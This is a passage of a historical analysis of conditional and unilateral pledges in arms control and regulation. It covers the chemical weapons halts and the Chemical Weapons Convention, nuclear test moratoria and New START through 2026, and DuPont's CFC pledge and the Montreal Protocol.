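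The United States also stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 and did not start again for 18 years. The Soviet Union kept producing them. Washington had never threatened to resume production if the Soviets did not stop too, so the Soviet government could benefit from the pause without doing anything in return. In the 1980s President Reagan's officials argued that American restraint had failed, and they wanted binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix on the way to the target and form a nerve agent. Congress approved the money in 1985 but barred final assembly before October 1987.

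### The offers of 1987 to 1991

In Prague on 10 April 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country had stopped making chemical weapons and was building a plant to destroy them. He attached no condition. The United States nevertheless began producing binary weapons that December. The two superpowers had now each halted production alone, 18 years apart, and neither halt had made the other country stop.

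Gorbachev did more than Nixon to open his country's chemical weapons to inspection. In 1984, Reagan's vice-president, George H. W. Bush, had proposed short-notice inspections at any site. Many diplomats thought Washington had made the proposal because Moscow was sure to refuse. Moscow accepted mandatory short-notice inspections in August 1987, and in October it invited foreign diplomats to a military base at Shikhany to look at its chemical munitions.

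Bush, by then president, made a conditional offer to the United Nations in September 1989. He dropped some of its conditions 20 months later, after the Gulf War.

| Date | What the United States would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | Destroy more than 80 per cent of its stocks before a treaty was ready | The Soviet Union cuts to an equal level, under agreed inspections |
| September 1989 | Destroy 98 per cent in a treaty's first eight years | The Soviet Union joins the treaty |
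| September 1989 | Destroy the last 2 per cent within ten years | Every country able to make chemical weapons joins |
| May 1991 | Destroy everything within ten years | The treaty enters into force |
| May 1991 | Give up the use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation | The treaty enters into force |

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, answered the 1989 offer a day later by proposing to go further. On 1 June 1990 the two presidents signed an accord to end production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Under the accord, inspectors from both countries would watch the destruction (HISTORY.com Editors, 2010, *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production*). In this case a public conditional offer brought a rival to the same terms in about eight months.

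The offer required little sacrifice, however, because Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy its ageing chemical weapons as a condition of getting new binary ones, and Gorbachev had already stopped production. The accord never took effect because the governments did not finish the inspection rules or ratify it.

Bush's condition on the last 2 per cent caused trouble in Geneva, where about 40 countries were negotiating a worldwide ban. If a single country had refused to join, the United States could have kept a reserve permanently. The United States also wanted to keep the right to retaliate with gas. Negotiators from developing countries objected that they would have to give up everything while a great power kept some, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

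In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) promised to give up both the reserve and the right to retaliate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called this a unilateral renunciation in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, but both commitments depended on the treaty entering into force. Bush had replaced a condition that any country outside the treaty could block with one that enough ratifications would meet. He also proposed that members refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with countries that stayed out. Negotiators completed the text on 7 August 1992 (Fitzwater 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

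Dropping the conditions probably did more to finish the treaty than the conditional offer had. The 1989 offer produced agreement between two governments that were already moving toward it. The 1991 decision removed a specific obstacle for everyone else, and the text was ready 15 months later. It is hard to be more certain because the Gulf War had just made chemical weapons seem an urgent danger, the Soviet Union collapsed that December, and Washington also retreated in 1991 from its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which made the treaty easier for many governments to accept. The earlier bargaining may have helped too, because Bush could more easily give up his reserve once Moscow had agreed to destroy most of its own.

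### How the Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to make, hold or use chemical weapons, even in reply to a gas attack. Zanders notes that most governments have withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 protocol to avoid contradicting the convention.

The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but not before January 1995. Any 65 countries were enough, whatever the size of their stocks, so the treaty could begin without the United States or Russia, which held almost all the weapons. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the starting date as 29 April 1997. The United States Senate, after delaying for more than three years, approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. Further delay would have left American companies facing trade limits and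 the country without a seat on the governing council. Russia ratified that November. The deadline set by other countries seems to have pushed both governments to act.

Each member must declare its chemical weapons and weapons plants within 30 days of joining. It must also declare civilian factories that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks that can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War. Factories now use huge quantities of it to make plastics.

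The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check these declarations. At a plant that destroys weapons, they stay on site for as long as it operates. In the 2010s the OPCW also inspected about 240 of some 5,000 civilian industrial sites a year, or each site once every 20 years on average, though it visited the riskier ones more often.

A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection at any place, declared or not.

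1. The accuser sends its request to the OPCW and names the site.
2. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so.
3. The inspectors give the accused country at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival. They then watch the exits of the site while the two sides negotiate over access.
4. The accused country must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. They may then stay for up to 84 hours.

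The accused country can therefore spend several days cleaning up before anyone enters a building. This delay is tolerable for a large factory, where pipes and soil hold chemical traces for a long time, but less so for a small laboratory.

Members also limit their trade with non-members. They may not send them Schedule 1 chemicals, and since April 2000 they have not traded Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. To sell them Schedule 3 chemicals, members need a certificate of the buyer's intended use. A country can stay outside the treaty and keep its weapons, but its chemical companies lose customers and suppliers.

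### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

By the end of the 1980s the main chemical industry associations supported the treaty, even though inspectors at civilian plants could have seen recipes and production methods that companies had spent years developing. Their members gave up almost no business by agreeing not to make weapons, because they earned their money from products such as plastics and pesticides. Iraq had made its poison gas with equipment and ingredients from Western suppliers, which had embarrassed the whole industry and led governments to tighten export controls. In September 1989 company representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and promised to help with a ban. By taking part they could also influence the inspection rules.

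From 1988 governments tested those rules with trial inspections at working chemical plants. The inspectors had to show that a plant was not making weapons, but without learning how it made everything else. The negotiators' solution is called managed access. For a challenge inspection, the treaty lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. If a site has many buildings, the host can ask the inspectors to choose a limited number at random. The company cannot know which ones they will pick, so hiding anything in any of them would be risky.

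Chemical samples pose the greatest risk to trade secrets, because a full analysis could identify everything in a mixture. The OPCW's instruments have a mode that compares a sample with a library of weapons-related chemicals and shows the inspector only the matches. The inspector can check for sarin or its ingredients without learning anything about the company's own product.

American chemical companies later had a financial reason to campaign for ratification. Their trade association estimated that the limits on non-members could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. Unlike the whaling companies, which had to give up part of their catch, the chemical companies stood to lose more by staying out of the agreement than by joining it.

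### Declared stocks and hidden ones

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last weapon, a sarin rocket in Kentucky, in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, the Americans by more than 11 years, partly because of local opposition to burning weapons near towns. Neither used the other's delay as a reason to start producing again. Inspectors were counting the remaining weapons, so each government could see that the other was late but not rebuilding.

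The record is much worse for weapons that governments did not declare. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 but hid some shells filled with mustard gas, and the shells became known only after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed this type of agent in secret. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

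Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them up. OPCW staff soon found gaps in its declaration, and in 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In its monthly update of 26 May 2026, the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the new authorities had found a cache of undeclared weapons (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026).

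The full truth about chemical weapons in Libya and Syria came out only after new governments opened the sites. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, even of Syria. Governments worried that a cheating state might clean up a site before inspectors arrived, then cite their failure to find anything as proof of innocence. They may also have expected the accused state to accuse them in return.

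Syrian authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in the country since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the new government's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

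## Nuclear tests: halts that rivals matched and halts they ignored

A nuclear test is much harder to hide than a store of nerve agent. A test in the air scatters radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, and one underground shakes the earth like an earthquake. The nuclear powers could therefore usually tell whether a rival had stopped testing. Several times over four decades, they made each other much the same promise to stop if the others did, with very different results.

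The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Tests let designers make bombs lighter and more powerful, but they also spread fallout around the world. Public opposition grew after an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### The two offers of 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, days after completing its most intensive series so far. The *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958) states that the Soviet government would no longer consider itself bound by the halt if the other nuclear powers carried on testing. The Soviet Union set no deadline for them to stop.

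The United States had already announced a series of tests in the Pacific, and it went ahead with them four weeks after the Soviet Union renounced testing. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), President Eisenhower complained that Moscow had renounced testing "in bold headlines" but kept the right to resume "in small type". He also proposed that technicians from both sides study how to police a halt, and Khrushchev agreed. Each government wanted testing to stop just after its own tests. Eisenhower's science advisers had concluded that a halt would keep the United States ahead for several years, provided it came after the Pacific series.

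Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August. They designed a network of about 180 control posts, which would collect radioactive debris, listen for pressure waves in air and water, pick up radio signals and record tremors. Debris was good evidence of a test in the air. According to a CIA article on the system, posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would detect a one-kiloton explosion up to 10 kilometres high. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

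Underground tests were much harder to identify. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look the same on their instruments as a deep five-kiloton explosion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles at the site of each one.

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower made his own offer in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). He proposed opening talks on a permanent ban by 31 October. The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would then renew the halt a year at a time, as long as an inspection system was working and the two sides were making progress on wider arms control.

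Khrushchev accepted the date about a week later in an interview with *Pravda*, according to the *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, an American intelligence note to the secretary of state. He considered himself free to test until then because the Americans and British had not stopped in the spring. Both sides then tested as fast as they could before the deadline, and the Americans set off 37 explosions in Nevada in seven weeks.

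The United States and Britain stopped testing on time, but the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. The Americans had detected and announced the tests by 7 November. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) said the United States was released from its offer but would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too, less than 11 weeks after Eisenhower's offer.

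The August offer probably succeeded where the March one failed because it gave everyone the same date to stop and time to finish their tests first. World opinion, pressure from allies and fear that more countries would get the bomb also pushed both governments towards a halt, though neither was eager. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, passed on a theory that Soviet scientists had learned in Geneva how far behind they were and had lost interest in stopping (Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop*).

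### How the halt ended in 1961

Underground tests in Nevada in October 1958 produced weaker tremors than the experts behind the Geneva plan had assumed. The *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* records that American scientists were already looking for ways to improve the system in January 1959. The new data implied that the plan's 180 posts would be as reliable for 20-kiloton explosions as the experts had promised for 5-kiloton ones. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300 by setting off its bomb in a huge underground cavity. (An American experiment in 1966 found a factor of about 70.) Soviet scientists rejected most of this, suspecting that Washington wanted to use inspectors as spies.

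Meanwhile the promises became less binding. Eisenhower extended the American halt to the end of 1959. The Soviet government then pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire two days later, after which the United States would be free to test but would give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959).

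His statement also promised to continue "laboratory-type experimentation". From January 1960 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about 35 experiments in which the chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. Whether an explosion that small counts as a test is still disputed.

France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and more than 50 by early November, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The Soviet government blamed the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. Because France was a Western power, the wording of the 1959 pledge arguably allowed the Soviet tests, but few people abroad accepted the excuse. A 1961 Time cover story describes protests by Danish workers, by anti-nuclear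 campaigners in London and Tokyo, and by African trade unionists who had marched against the French bomb.

The Americans knew about the first explosion almost at once, but they had missed the preparation. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in early July that testing would resume, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had objected in vain. President Kennedy ordered small underground tests, which began on 15 September, but the United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Breakout time mattered because a country could fully observe the halt while secretly preparing a large series of tests, and so gain a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

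### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The pledge covered only tests that could be detected without inspections, and he said it was no substitute for a treaty. On 2 July, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text after ten days of talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

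Khrushchev admired Kennedy's speech, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. But the pledge alone does not explain the Soviet response, because Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators before Kennedy spoke. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests by the end of that year, so neither gave up much by waiting. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which opposed a test ban and was building its own bomb.

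The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections. For a ban on all tests, Washington wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, while Khrushchev would allow no more than three. Richards and Zavales recount in their history of test monitoring that most people in 1963 thought seismology could not verify a ban on underground tests, and this did much to keep them out of the treaty. Each side could watch for explosions in the air with its own aircraft and instruments, and later with satellites.

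Khrushchev had twice refused the same limited ban, in 1961 and 1962. His change of mind therefore owed more to events since then than to the pledge, though the pledge may have helped by showing that Kennedy was ready to settle. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The superpowers moved their tests underground and kept testing at a fast pace for decades.

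### Gorbachev's halt, which Washington declined

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He kept extending the halt, hoping that President Reagan would join it.

| Announced | How long the Soviet halt would last |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | Until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped |
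| January 1986 | Until 31 March |
| March 1986 | Until the next American test after 31 March |
| May 1986 | Until 6 August, despite an American test in April |
| August 1986 | Until 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | Until the first American test of 1987 |

The United States tested more than 20 times during the Soviet halt. Reagan's officials argued that Moscow had rushed through a batch of tests before stopping, that nobody could verify the halt, and that America needed tests as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. They were also developing new weapons, including an X-ray laser for missile defence. Washington therefore seems to have preferred testing even if Moscow stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. The Americans tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, after 19 months without a test. Gorbachev's repeated extensions of the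 halt had probably weakened his threat to resume, because he had already let one American test pass without resuming.

The halt did weaken the argument about verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American scientists had the first instruments running that July and eventually ran three stations about 200 kilometres from the site. Soviet officials had argued over foreign monitoring posts since 1958, but they admitted this private group within weeks. The scientists had to switch the stations off during Soviet tests.

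Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction at once, so it sends strong waves through the body of the earth and weak ones along the surface. An earthquake, in which rocks slide past each other, makes stronger surface waves for its size. To estimate the size of a Soviet test, they could use a formula of this kind for hard rock:

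magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

In the formula for Nevada, where hotter rock absorbs more of the signal, the first number is about 0.4 lower. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1, which would imply roughly 500 kilotons under the Nevada formula. A 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and Reagan's administration said Moscow had probably broken it. Data from the new stations strengthened the case that American officials had overestimated Soviet tests. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site.

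Congress was more receptive than the White House. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also refrained, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October.

### The halts of 1991 and 1992

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991, when he announced a one-year halt to Soviet tests and said he hoped the other nuclear powers would follow. He gave up little, because the Soviet Union had not tested since October 1990 and Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site in August after years of local protest. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, and President Yeltsin continued the halt for Russia.

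France suspended its tests in April 1992, six months after Gorbachev's announcement, and President Mitterrand asked the other powers to do the same. The United States stopped a year after the announcement, over President George H. W. Bush's opposition. Congress passed a nine-month halt, to be followed by no more than 15 tests, and then a ban from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Bush signed it on 2 October 1992 because the spending bill that contained it also paid for a giant particle collider in Texas, his home state, and an election was a month away. Britain tested in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too.

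The Soviet halt gave supporters of a US halt in Congress a strong argument, since the main reason for testing new warheads had been to counter Soviet ones. But the end of the Cold War had weakened that reason anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the Soviet halt mattered. These halts lasted, unlike Gorbachev's earlier one, and the simplest explanation is that the rivals now wanted to stop.

President Clinton extended the American halt in July 1993 on condition that no other country tested. China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a test but did not hold one, much as Eisenhower had not resumed testing after the Soviet tests of November 1958. Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand, resumed French testing in September 1995 and held six of eight planned tests amid boycotts of French wine. He then backed a complete test ban. China held its last announced test on 29 July 1996,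 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly tested since.

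### Threats to test, and the lapse of New START

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. An underground nuclear test in Nevada would take at least 36 months to prepare, according to *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), a statement by the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear limits. In November President Putin told his officials to draft proposals on preparing Russian tests.

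Trump's condition depends on whether other countries are testing, which is hard to establish at very low yields. American officials say China set off a 10-ton nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The formula for hard rock gives an explosion of that size a magnitude of about 3, and more than 100,000 earthquakes at least that large occur every year. International monitoring data on the event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but American officials treat this uncertainty as a reason to doubt the treaty. The US mission to the United Nations said in October 2026 that the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

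A less formal solution would be for each country to let the other visit its test site. CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed such visits with Beijing, and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

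Russia's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that Trump's order directly threatened the moratorium, which Russia was still observing (RT's *Захарова* (2026)). On 15 November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if they did (Moscow 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026)).

Putin had meanwhile made a conditional offer to limit the weapons themselves. New START, a 2010 treaty due to expire on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to the limits for another year if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" and did nothing to upset the nuclear balance (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Two weeks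 later Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea.

Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not formally replied by the day before the treaty expired. The next day, Trump called for a new and better treaty, which his officials wanted to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China refused to take part. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. At least for a time, Russia kept to the limits even though the United States had not agreed to them, and the United States had not clearly broken them.

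Neither country can check such a cap well. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. Satellites can count launchers with fairly high confidence, but not the warheads inside each missile, according to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, an analysis from Stanford's CISAC. American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, while the treaty was still in force. Both countries have spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could do so faster than the United States.

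In July 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to keep the limits (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). In October he said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks (RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026)). Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no warhead limits and does not mention testing. They set no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The year that Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

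## CFCs: DuPont's pledge and the Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, one of its best-known products, if scientists showed that they did harm. Unlike the American and Russian offers on tests and warheads, this promise did not depend on what rivals did.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are a family of chemicals that do not burn and are barely poisonous, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. DuPont sold them as Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its main rivals were ICI in Britain, Hoechst in West Germany, Atochem in France and Allied in the United States.

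In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks the ozone that shields the ground from that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and harms crops.

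### The pledge of 1975

A DuPont official told Congress in December 1974 that the company would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. DuPont repeated the promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975. It said "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. Greenpeace quotes the advertisement in a hostile case study, *Du Pont*.

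The pledge did not say who would judge the evidence, how much ozone had to disappear or how soon production would end, so DuPont could decide for itself whether the evidence was strong enough. The company also asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years while the industry paid for research, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy based partly on interviews with its officials.

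Companies that bought CFCs began dropping them before the evidence was settled. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take them out of its sprays, other big brands followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments refused to do the same, so ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays, and DuPont learned how much it could lose by stopping when rivals didn't. By Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont and the other US producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban. It also left them with idle factories, and for more than a decade their prices barely kept up with inflation.

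After the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to limit other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the plan. In 1982 and 1983 the academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped paying for research into substitutes.

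### From refusal to phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring, which no model had predicted. The following summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause serious ozone losses under almost every assumption. In its 1986 position statement, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but it noted that world production had climbed back to the level of the mid-1970s. That September it publicly supported a worldwide limit on production.

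Unlike in the advertisement, DuPont was now offering to accept a limit that also bound its rivals. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its support depended on American negotiators making sure that European producers gained no advantage. DuPont also hoped that an international limit would prevent a stricter American one. The European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted only a limit that left room for some growth.

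Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Within months, new measurements made the cut look too small, and in February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the company stood by its 1975 commitment but that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

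On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA helped organise, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the populated northern latitudes, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. He and Steed recommended that DuPont give up CFCs. On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal, the company announced that it would.

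DuPont set no timetable at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* contrasted this with a promise by 15 makers of foam packaging, a few weeks later, to switch from CFCs by the end of the year. DuPont soon named 2000 as its goal. In January 1990 it testified that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation). In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own deadline (*Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). It later planned to finish in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs.

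### What the rivals did

DuPont's announcement was not conditional on what its competitors did, and they responded at different speeds. Most of the dates below come from Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| ICI (Britain) | In March 1988, promised more investment in substitutes but no end to CFCs |
| Pennwalt and Allied-Signal (US) | By August 1988, said they would leave the business, without a date |
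| Hoechst (West Germany) | In December 1988, promised to stop by 1999; in April 1989, by 1995; stopped in 1994 |
| Solvay (West Germany) | In April 1989, adopted the 1995 date |
| Atochem (France) | Opposed the Protocol until it was signed, then accepted it; in 1990 still wanted a slower phase-out than Hoechst |

The two American companies followed within five months, and DuPont's decision very likely hurried them. A DuPont vice-president had argued for speed because he expected other producers to announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. ICI treated the news as unremarkable. One of its managers, Mike Harris, said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear.

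Hoechst acted after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, and while Greenpeace was campaigning against the company. CFCs made up only about 0.5 per cent of its sales. Hoechst and Solvay then pressed their government to seek the same cuts across Europe, so that competitors in other countries would not take their customers. In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The next day President Bush said that the United States would too, provided that safe substitutes were available.

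These firms did fall into line, though more slowly than the dates suggest, because most were pledging to stop at a date years away. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, from August 1988, a trade association official expected other companies to make CFCs for customers DuPont left without supplies. By then, however, the treaty limited what those companies could produce.

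### Profit or evidence

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont backed regulation mainly because it expected to make money. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were still available, so only governments could create that market. A blog post on the dispute, *Lost in ozone again* (2011), adds that in 1980 DuPont patented a way to make HFC-134a, the leading substitute, and that it applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the Protocol. The head of its Freon division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

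The legal scholar Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects much of this in *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (Grist, 2011). DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research. It gave the EPA the same assessment in 1986 and had done no research in between. It protested against the 50 per cent cut throughout the negotiations. The technical advances came from early 1988 onwards, and the threat of regulation prompted the work. Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article whose writers interviewed ICI executives and believed them. His description fits an article that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner.

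Falkner takes a position between them. He points out that the panel's report did not oblige anyone to stop making CFCs. DuPont could have kept defending the Protocol's 50 per cent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. On his account, DuPont saw where regulation was heading and moved early to influence it. It could afford to because CFCs made up 2 per cent of its revenue.

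The best evidence on whether DuPont had commercial motives would be its internal profit forecasts from the summer of 1986, when it decided to support a limit on CFCs. If managers were already counting on higher earnings from substitutes, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision, but this proves little if the company had worked out the finances two years earlier.

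DuPont's public conduct is stronger evidence. A company with a substitute ready for sale would have wanted a rapid ban, but DuPont opposed deep cuts in 1987, refused in early March 1988 to stop making CFCs, and argued against a 1996 deadline in 1990. Having a patent on a chemical process also didn't mean having a product to sell. When DuPont announced its phase-out, its substitutes were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Research spending rose from over $30 million in 1988 to over $45 million in 1989. By 1991, with HFC-134a reaching the market, the company was urging the EPA to speed up the ban.

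Parson therefore seems right that DuPont was reacting to science and the threat of regulation up to March 1988. The profit motive better explains its later enthusiasm. The 1975 pledge probably mattered less than either. It gave the senators something to hold the company to and made Heckert's refusal harder to defend once the panel had reported. But the pledge had been in force for 13 years by then, and until then DuPont had always been able to say that the evidence was not good enough.

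### A treaty with a threshold

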